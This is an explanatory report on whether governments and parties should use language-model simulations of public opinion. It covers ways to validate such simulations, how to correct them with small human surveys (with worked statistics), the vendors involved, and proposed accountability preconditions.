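A ministry can estimate a simulation's error on policy options it has not surveyed by testing a random sample of the options. Suppose it lists every version of a charge that it would consider, and ten prices, three uses for the money and two sets of hours give 60 versions. It picks 12 at random, asks real people about those, and measures the simulation's error. Because the 12 were chosen at random from a complete list, their error is a fair guide to the error on the other 48, and the ministry can calculate a margin of error for that estimate. This works even if the model is biased or has memorized some of the questions. If the ministry also wants to improve the prompt, it should do so on some of the 12 versions and measure the error on the rest. The result applies only to the 60 versions on the list, and only to what people say about them at the time of the survey.

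### Cheap checks before a survey

Even a small survey costs money, so it helps to reject a bad simulation before running one. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026) propose two checks that need little or no human data in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* They tested the checks on nine models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini. The models played men, women and the average person, and rated how much the kinds of claims that fact-checkers review might harm particular groups.

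One check tests whether simulated ratings are logically consistent. If men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2 out of 6 on average and women rate it at 4, the average for everyone must lie between 2 and 4. In only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt did the simulated average fall between the two groups' ratings for at least 80% of the claims. A stricter version tests whether one fixed mixture of men and women could produce all the averages on a topic, and 19 of the 96 passed. Some failures are probably harmless, because when a model gives men and women almost the same rating, a tiny variation is enough to put the overall average outside that range.

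The other check compares the simulation with what subject experts would expect. Men and women should agree about the harmfulness of "A circle is round", and earlier surveys suggest that they should differ on claims about abortion. No model got both right. The oldest version of GPT-3.5 put women 3.4 points above men on abortion claims, but also half a point above on harmless ones. GPT-4 correctly showed no difference on the harmless claims, but it also showed almost none on abortion. Training the models on human answers, or putting examples in the prompt, generally improved results on this check but made little difference to logical consistency.

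A ministry could run the same checks on the rush-hour charge in an afternoon. It could ask the simulation for support among Democrats, Republicans, independents and the whole population, then check that the overall figure falls between the highest and lowest group figures. A simulation that fails should not be used, though one that passes may still be wrong about all three groups.

### Correcting a simulation with a small survey

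Simulated answers can be useful without replacing people. *Large Language Models* (2024), the paper that sets out the econometric framework above, recommends collecting at least some human answers and using the simulation to amplify them. Statisticians have long combined surveys with predictions in this way, as *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) explains. The modern version, prediction-powered inference, uses this formula:

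estimate = human mean + w × (simulated mean in the large sample − simulated mean for the surveyed people)

Suppose a ministry surveys 500 randomly chosen residents of a city, and 51% support the charge. It then simulates the same 500 people without showing the model their answers. In the simulation, 60% support the charge, and 30% of the simulated answers differ from the real ones. Finally, the ministry simulates a very large random sample of the city's residents, and 62% of the simulated residents support the charge.

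The 62% is not reliable alone, since the simulation was 9 points too favourable for the 500 people the ministry could check. But that bias affects both simulated figures, so subtracting one from the other removes most of it. The remaining 2-point difference suggests that the 500 people happened to include slightly too few residents of the kind who support the charge. With a weight, w, of 1, the estimate is 51 + (62 − 60), or 53%.

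That estimate is less precise than the survey alone. A survey's margin of error depends on the variance of people's answers, which is 0.51 × 0.49, or 0.25. When the simulated answers get full weight, it depends on the variance of the difference between each person's real and simulated answers, which is 0.30 − 0.09², or 0.29, because so many simulated answers are wrong.

The best weight is the covariance between real and simulated answers, divided by the variance of the simulated ones:

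1. The share of people who support the charge in both sets of answers is (0.51 + 0.60 − 0.30) / 2, or 0.405.
2. If the two sets were unrelated, that share would be 0.51 × 0.60, or 0.306. The covariance is the difference, 0.099.
3. The variance of the simulated answers is 0.60 × 0.40, or 0.24.
4. The best weight is 0.099 / 0.24, or about 0.41.

The estimate is then 51 + 0.41 × 2, or 51.8%. The variance falls to 0.25 − 0.099² / 0.24, or 0.21.

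| Weight on the simulation | Estimate | Margin of error (points) | Equivalent number of real respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (survey alone) | 51.0% | 4.4 | 500 |
| 0.41 (best) | 51.8% | 4.0 | about 600 |
| 1 (full) | 53.0% | 4.7 | about 430 |

The simulation provides about as much information as 100 extra respondents would. That is a meaningful saving, but the ministry still can't tell whether a majority supports the charge.

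The gain depends almost entirely on the correlation, r, between each person's real and simulated answers, because the equivalent sample is about 1 / (1 − r²) times the real one. In this example r is 0.40, but it averaged about 0.2 for the Columbia team's digital twins, which would add only about 20 respondents to 500. Hullman and colleagues report gains of a similar size in practice. One study combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 simulated ones, and the combined data were equivalent to at most 11,275 human decisions. Another used 100 real answers to each of two large surveys and gained up to 14%. Pollsters who already weight their results by party and education would probably gain less, since much of the model's information about a person comes from those same facts.

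The method rests on several assumptions:

- The surveyed people and the personas in the large sample come from the same population, or the ministry can weight them to match. If opponents of the charge refuse to answer the survey, the correction faithfully reproduces that bias.
- The ministry uses the same model, prompt and settings for both simulated groups, and the model has not been trained on these people's answers.
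- Both samples are reasonably large. The guarantee concerns the method's average performance over many surveys, so any one estimate can still be off. A result for Republicans alone would depend on the number of Republicans among the 500.
- Real people can already answer the question, so the method can't predict how they will feel once the charge is in force.

When simulated answers are combined with a small human sample, they don't have to be accurate, which is the main advantage over validate-then-simulate. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) explains that biased answers can still improve the estimate if they contain some information about people. The best weight for a useless simulation is near zero, so it does almost no harm. The same approach works for experiments. Van Loon and Kanopka show how to estimate a treatment effect without bias using real answers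 from some participants and model predictions for all of them.

Hullman and colleagues suggest that by the time a researcher has asked enough people to measure a simulation's bias, those people's answers may be sufficient without the simulation. Using human answers to correct a simulation makes most sense when each extra respondent is expensive or when there are many questions. *Rectification Difficulty* describes how to use earlier surveys, in which people and a model answered the same questions, to predict which new questions the model will help with least. A ministry could then devote more of its interviews to those questions.

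### Earlier cases against these standards

The table applies three of the standards to five simulations from earlier sections, none of which meets all three. Meeting a standard doesn't guarantee accuracy, since Verasight's Senate forecasts met the first one and were still less accurate than the polls.

| Case | Tested on fresh data? | Matched several patterns? | Stable when the set-up changed? |
|---|---|---|---|
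| Kozlowski and colleagues: COVID-19 disputes, GPT-3 | Yes, though they wrote the questions afterwards | Not tested beyond the direction of the party gap | Partly. Some answers changed with the wording |
| Verasight: 14 Senate races, GPT-6-sol | Yes. The team froze its forecasts five weeks ahead | Partly. Group differences had the right direction but were too small | Not shown. One model and one election |
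| Michailidis and colleagues: a copy of Twitter, GPT-4o mini | No | No. No version matched every benchmark | Yes, across repeated runs and three newer models |
| Cai and colleagues: affordable housing, Qwen 2.5 14B | Unclear. The survey is older than some of the models | No. The average matched, but the party results and the spread of answers did not | No. The result changed with the order of the questions |
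| Hou and colleagues: vaccine policies, Llama 3.1 8B | No. They compared several runs with the real figures and reported the best match | Partly. It followed the course of hesitancy and mostly agreed with experts' ranking | No. With some other models, certain policies raised hesitancy |

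## Whether simulated publics should inform government decisions

Documented government use of simulated publics is rare, and vendors have published far more about selling them to governments than governments have about using them. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) reports that public institutions increasingly use AI to anticipate reactions to their policies, but it doesn't name any of these institutions.

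### Who uses simulated publics

The best-connected vendor is probably Electric Twin, a British firm that sells synthetic audiences. Ben Warner, who advised Boris Johnson on data during the pandemic, co-founded it. Simon Case, a former head of the UK civil service, joined in 2026, according to UKTN's *Former head of the civil service joins British AI startup* (2026). In Government Transformation's interview *Permission to go*, Warner describes what departments could do with synthetic audiences and complains that it is hard to sell to them. According to CMOtech UK, the customers the firm names include the newspaper publisher News UK and the mobile operator Lebara.

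Official guidance barely covers the subject. The August 2025 generative AI policy of Government Communications, the UK government's communications service, allows staff to use AI to spot risks they hadn't considered and to support surveys. Its open-ended list of uses doesn't mention simulated audiences. The Spectator Australia's *Civil Servants Turn to AI Ministers to Test Policy Plans* (2025) reported that British officials were trying out proposals on AI "clones" of their ministers, which simulate the ministers rather than the public.

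RAND's *Could AI Help Improve How Public Policy Is Made?* (2025) describes a small pilot in which "virtual stakeholders" repeatedly evaluated a model's draft strategy for reducing violent crime. The final strategy was more detailed and closer to the evidence than one the model wrote in a single attempt, but RAND considers such drafts suitable only for starting a discussion among people. In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a report on using language models to make synthetic populations behave more like humans.

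Among pollsters, Gallup has the most fully described programme for simulating survey responses. Marlar and Ritter explain in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* that about 1,000 members of Gallup's US panel have given in-depth interviews since autumn 2025, which the firm Simile uses to build digital twins of them. Gallup will not use the twins for its published population estimates. It says the twins' early answers were close enough to human answers to justify more work, especially on topics the interviews had covered, but it gives no figures.

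Some vendors offer to simulate the government itself. Artificial Societies advertises networks of personas that represent regulators, senior civil servants and legislators' staff, so that a client can test a confidential position on them before announcing it.

### The case for official use

The argument for using simulations is that governments have to choose between options nobody has tried, often lack human evidence or can't get it in time, and would be better guided by a simulation than by the guess an official would otherwise make.

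Governments need evidence on untried options. Warner gives the example of the Treasury, which can't test its decisions in advance because they move markets. But simulations of untried options are the hardest to check. If a ministry simulates five versions of the rush-hour charge and introduces one, it never finds out how the public would have responded to the other four.

Checking the forecast against actual support for the version that went ahead doesn't solve the problem. Suppose all five versions would actually get 45% support, and the simulation makes independent errors on each, with a standard deviation of 7 points. The version that looks best will show about 53% on average, because the ministry has in effect picked the largest upward error. After the launch, it will learn that the forecast was too high, but not whether another version would have done better.

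A government can check a simulation by surveying people about a random sample of the options, or by simulating a charge that another city introduced after the model's training data ended. Neither check shows how people in the city considering the charge will feel after paying it for a year.

The claim that human evidence is slow or missing is weaker than it looks. Warner recalls that when he worked on Johnson's plan for a green industrial revolution, there was no survey data on many questions and no time to get it. But he also says that his team bought survey data through emergency procurement during the first lockdown, and that officials had closed this route by the second and third. The obstacle in the later lockdowns was the purchasing process, and a department would have to buy a simulation through a similar one. Surveys can also be quick, and YouGov offers to check its digital twins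 against live panellists within 30 minutes. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) describes online panels as still fairly cheap.

Rothschild and colleagues suspect that models are least accurate at simulating the groups that are most expensive to survey, so simulations may be less useful for people whom surveys struggle to reach. *What is “Synthetic Sample”*, from the research firm Verian, gives a likely reason, which is that older, less educated and rural people leave fewer traces online.

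Secrecy is a better argument for simulation. A ministry could simulate reactions to an unannounced tax without the leak that a survey would cause. But if it can't ask anyone, it also can't correct the simulation with human answers, so its estimates would be least reliable on its most sensitive questions.

Whether a simulation beats an official's guess depends on the question. The essay *Using AI for Political Polling* argues that a model will often anticipate answers at least as well as a human political expert. GPT-4 roughly matched pooled human forecasts of which messages would work. But an official who knows the policy and has old polls on similar ones is harder to beat than a member of the public. Support for a new policy is also harder to predict than the ranking of messages.

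A government could test, at little extra cost, whether a simulation predicts public opinion better than its officials do. Before each survey already planned, officials would record their own estimates and run the simulation, then compare both with the survey results. Averaging the two estimates might also be more accurate than using either alone. If officials are typically 10 points off and the simulation 8, and their errors are unrelated, the average is typically 6.4 points off (√(10² + 8²) / 2). The gain shrinks if the same news coverage has biased both estimates in the same direction.

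One advantage of a guess is that everybody knows it is a guess. Allen Porter argues in *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), a column for campaign professionals, that the main danger of synthetic voters is how reasonable their answers sound. A minister will probably trust "53%, with a breakdown by party and age" more than an adviser's hunch, even if such hunches have been more accurate in the past.

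The case for using simulated publics holds for early work, when an official has not yet drafted anything and nothing irreversible depends on the answer, but it is much weaker when a minister wants to know whether a majority will accept a proposed charge.

### Objections that accuracy would not remove

Suppose a future model could predict every resident's answer to every question about the charge. Some objections would remain.

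Consultation gives people a say as well as giving the government information. If night-shift nurses object to the charge, a perfect simulation could reveal the objection, but it couldn't let the nurses argue for an exemption, hear the ministry's reply, complain if the reply was poor, or accept a compromise. Defenders of simulation fairly point out that real consultations often attract the same few organised groups, while a synthetic sample at least includes people who never write in. But that is a reason to find out who is missing and invite them.

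Luo and colleagues add that a simulation can turn a political question into a technical one. How much drivers should pay to make buses faster is a question of values. If the debate shifts to what the model predicts, influence passes to the people who can examine the model and those who commissioned it.

A simulated finding can also gain authority as others repeat it. In March 2026 the news site Axios reported that most people trust their own doctors and nurses, based on responses simulated by the company Aaru. According to Tangermann's *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*, Axios presented the finding as the views of American adults and later added a note that Aaru is an AI simulation firm. A website can correct one article fairly easily, but Luo and colleagues worry that officials may cite a provisional result from government files in later decisions, and that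 later modellers may calibrate against it. In Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, a professor who studies political campaigns, describes a wider problem, in which leaders who ask AI what the public thinks and repeat the answer to the public may help to make it true.

Using simulations makes responsibility harder to assign. If the charge turns out to hurt low-paid drivers, the minister can blame the simulation, the department that commissioned it can blame the developer, and the developer can blame the way the department used it. Luo and colleagues point out that legal remedies against discrimination require a decision that people can trace to someone. The flexibility of simulations adds to the problem, because an official who dislikes a result can rearrange the prompt and may get a different result.

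Greater accuracy makes the last objection stronger. Luo and colleagues give the example of a simulation of immigrants' behaviour, which could help a government design better services or find the most effective way to deport people. Governments already test their messages on real people, but a simulation has no respondents who might notice what the government is planning and tell a journalist.

### Three preconditions and whether governments could meet them

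Luo and colleagues propose three preconditions for using such simulations in policy: governments should not treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical outputs, simulate populations without their participation, or simulate without accountability.

A simulation that breaks results down by race, income, immigration status or disability should have no significant role in government decisions unless its developers have validated it against marginalised communities' own accounts, calibrated it on data that those communities helped to produce, and stated which differences within each group it can't capture. Otherwise the government should leave those groups out of the simulation and say so prominently in the policy record.

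Meeting the full standard is expensive, because a survey needs about 385 people from a group to measure its support for the charge to within 5 points. A ministry that has interviewed that many people from every group already has most of what it wanted from the simulation. Leaving a group out costs almost nothing, but the ministry may then hear nothing from that group, so the rule only works if the ministry consults the excluded groups directly.

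Luo and colleagues go too far when they say that past discrimination has shaped the historical data so that no independent ground truth exists for these groups. Such discrimination is a good reason to distrust arrest records or benefit claims as a benchmark for behaviour, but it is a weaker objection to a survey in which the ministry asks people for their present opinions.

Participation means that the affected communities help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions before anyone builds the model, compare its output with their own experience, and have a formal chance to contest the interpretation. A city could do this with the neighbours of a proposed housing site, but for a national policy somebody would have to choose who speaks for millions of people. The obvious representatives of Republicans and Democrats are party activists, but simulated partisans already resemble activists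 too closely.

Participation also takes weeks, which uses up the time the simulation was supposed to save, and it cannot be done in secret. A government that accepted participation as a precondition could not test unannounced taxes on a simulated public, the use where a survey is the worst substitute for simulation.

Accountability is the most practical of the three. Luo and colleagues want the official record to show who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios, who validated it and what it can't capture. The body that commissions a simulation should not control its validation, and people affected by the decision should have a formal way to challenge it.

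Much of this documentation is already required elsewhere. The code of AAPOR, the American pollsters' association, requires researchers to disclose to private clients and the public who sponsored the work, how they generated any AI responses, what instructions they gave to chatbots, and the limitations of the AI tools. The code binds only the association's members, but a ministry could copy the list into its contracts. Independent validation is harder because many commercial simulations are proprietary, but a ministry can run its own test survey and keep the questions from the vendor until the simulated answers are in.

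Luo and colleagues also ask developers to publish "simulation development and deployment reports", modelled on the documents that AI developers release with their models. Each report would cover who built the simulation and whom they consulted, how they validated it and why that was enough, who should interpret the results, and how earlier uses went. Developers would update it with every new use. Most of this is easy to write down, but failures are harder to record because vendors have little reason to publish their own, and a failure can't be observed if the policy is never adopted. Departments would do better to keep the record of failures themselves.

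They expect governments to adopt simulations slowly, partly because voters distrust AI and politicians fear being blamed for mistakes. They think this leaves time to set norms while the field is small. That seems right, although voluntary norms would have the least effect on the governments that most need restraint.

### When parties may use simulated focus groups

A political party doesn't owe the public a consultation, so it has more freedom to experiment. *Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed rules so far, which are for parties. It covers focus groups, in which a party observes a discussion among perhaps six to ten people to learn how voters think and talk.

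For Novelli and colleagues, the main question is what the party wants from the group. If it wants to see how people form and defend political views in conversation, they rule out simulated participants, however low the stakes. Simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift from their personas and suppress minority opinions, which distorts the behaviour the party is trying to observe. AI may still help the human moderator prepare questions.

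If the party instead wants to compare messages or see how well a message holds up under attack, a simulation may help. How closely the simulation must be tied to real people depends on how serious a mistake would be.

| Stakes | Examples | Minimum tie to real people |
|---|---|---|
| Internal learning only | Brainstorming, rough shortlists | Personas that a model plays without any voter data, or personas built from data |
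| Limited, reversible choices | Scheduling, drafting answers to common questions | Personas built from data, with a quick human check where possible |
| High stakes | Paid advertising, choosing whom to target | Correction with human answers, then live groups or experiments before launch |

They illustrate the rules with an invented campaign that has three messages for swing voters. Simulated voters prefer message A, and the party drops the weakest of the three. Live groups then respond most strongly to B and express doubts about A that the simulated voters had not. The party uses the simulation again to attack B on cost, rewrites it, and tests the new version on a live group. This is a sensible way to work, but an invented example can't show that the rules lead to better decisions.

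The rules also assume that personas built from more data give better evidence, but the record on that is mixed, as Verasight's and Prolific's tests showed. The error measured on similar questions is a safer guide than the amount of data. The requirement for human correction when the stakes are high has much better support.

Novelli and colleagues would ban simulating another party's voters to design attacks on it, tuning messages to discourage particular groups from voting, and using simulated groups to perfect disinformation. They admit that nothing enforces these bans. They also warn that a faction inside a party may commission simulations until one produces the result it wants, so they propose that one team commission the work and another interpret it.

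Their most original worry is about lost skill. A simulation takes hours and live groups take weeks, so a party under pressure will keep choosing the simulation. After a few campaigns, its staff may no longer be able to tell polite agreement from real enthusiasm. A party that never did such research has less to lose, and might gain from a cheap substitute. A government department has a further reason to worry, because it would need the surveys it stopped commissioning to find out that its simulation was wrong.

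### Five uses, from the safest to the least defensible

Survey organisations set similar limits. In a report for AAPOR, Rothschild and colleagues, a task force of 13 people from organisations including Gallup, Pew and the US Census Bureau, consider simulated answers the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. They see the risk rising from testing a questionnaire, to filling gaps in human data, to replacing respondents altogether. NORC states its position in the title *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents*. NORC and Gallup both earn their income from surveys of real people, and Jenny Marlar of Gallup co-chaired the task force. These opinions are therefore not wholly independent or disinterested, but they agree with tests by researchers who have no commercial interest in the question.

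The table applies the same idea to government.

| Use | Evidence that would justify it | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| Testing question wording | The simulation finds faults that people also run into | A few bad questions, if people test the questionnaire too |
| Screening messages before a human trial | It picks the better messages on similar issues more often than staff do | A good message never reaches the trial |
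| Looking for overlooked reactions | It produces objections that staff had missed and real people later raise | Wasted time, or false confidence that the list is complete |
| Estimating support | Its error is small on a random sample of the options under discussion, measured on the same population | The government adopts a policy that most people oppose, or drops one they would accept |
| Replacing consultation | No accuracy score would be enough | People lose their say in a decision that affects them |

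Testing question wording is safe mainly because much of it doesn't require realistic people. A simulation can reveal that a questionnaire asks people how they would spend the money from a congestion charge after they have said they've never heard of the charge. It may not show whether real people understand the word "congestion". *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans*, a presentation by Huang, a NORC statistician, concludes that answers from off-the-shelf models are too unlike human ones to be much help in designing or evaluating questions, although further training on human answers made a significant difference. A government could use a simulation to catch broken logic now and still try the questions on a few dozen people.

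Screening messages has the best evidence behind it, but the risk is that nobody tests the rejected messages. A ministry that simulates 20 arguments for the charge and sends the top four to a trial on real people should add two of the other 16, picked at random. If the random pair keeps doing as well as the top four, the screening is worthless. This check adds two groups to each trial.

A simulation can help find overlooked reactions without accurately estimating how common they are. If one persona asks what happens to carers who drive to several homes a day, the question is useful even if the simulation gets the number of carers badly wrong. Someone can then ring a care company to check whether the concern is real. There is still little evidence that simulations do this well. A ministry could test this by simulating the public's response to a proposal that went to consultation after the model's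 training data ended, then counting how many of the real objections the simulation had produced and how many of those its own staff had listed. The main risk is that officials treat the simulated list of reactions as complete.

Using simulations to estimate public support requires much stronger evidence than is available so far, particularly for individual parties, where even the best housing simulation made errors. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit research group, is developing a test that compares a model's predicted spread of opinion with a real group's answers to a hypothetical policy question. According to eWEEK, there is no agreed standard for how closely the two must match. For a ministry, the accuracy required depends on how evenly the public is divided. When opinion is closely split, the ministry should survey real people and use the simulation only to make the survey's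 estimate more precise.

Even an accurate simulation can't replace public consultation, because the people affected would have no part in the decision. It also wouldn't satisfy a legal requirement to consult. Officials can use a simulation beforehand to help decide whom to invite and which objections to address in the consultation paper.
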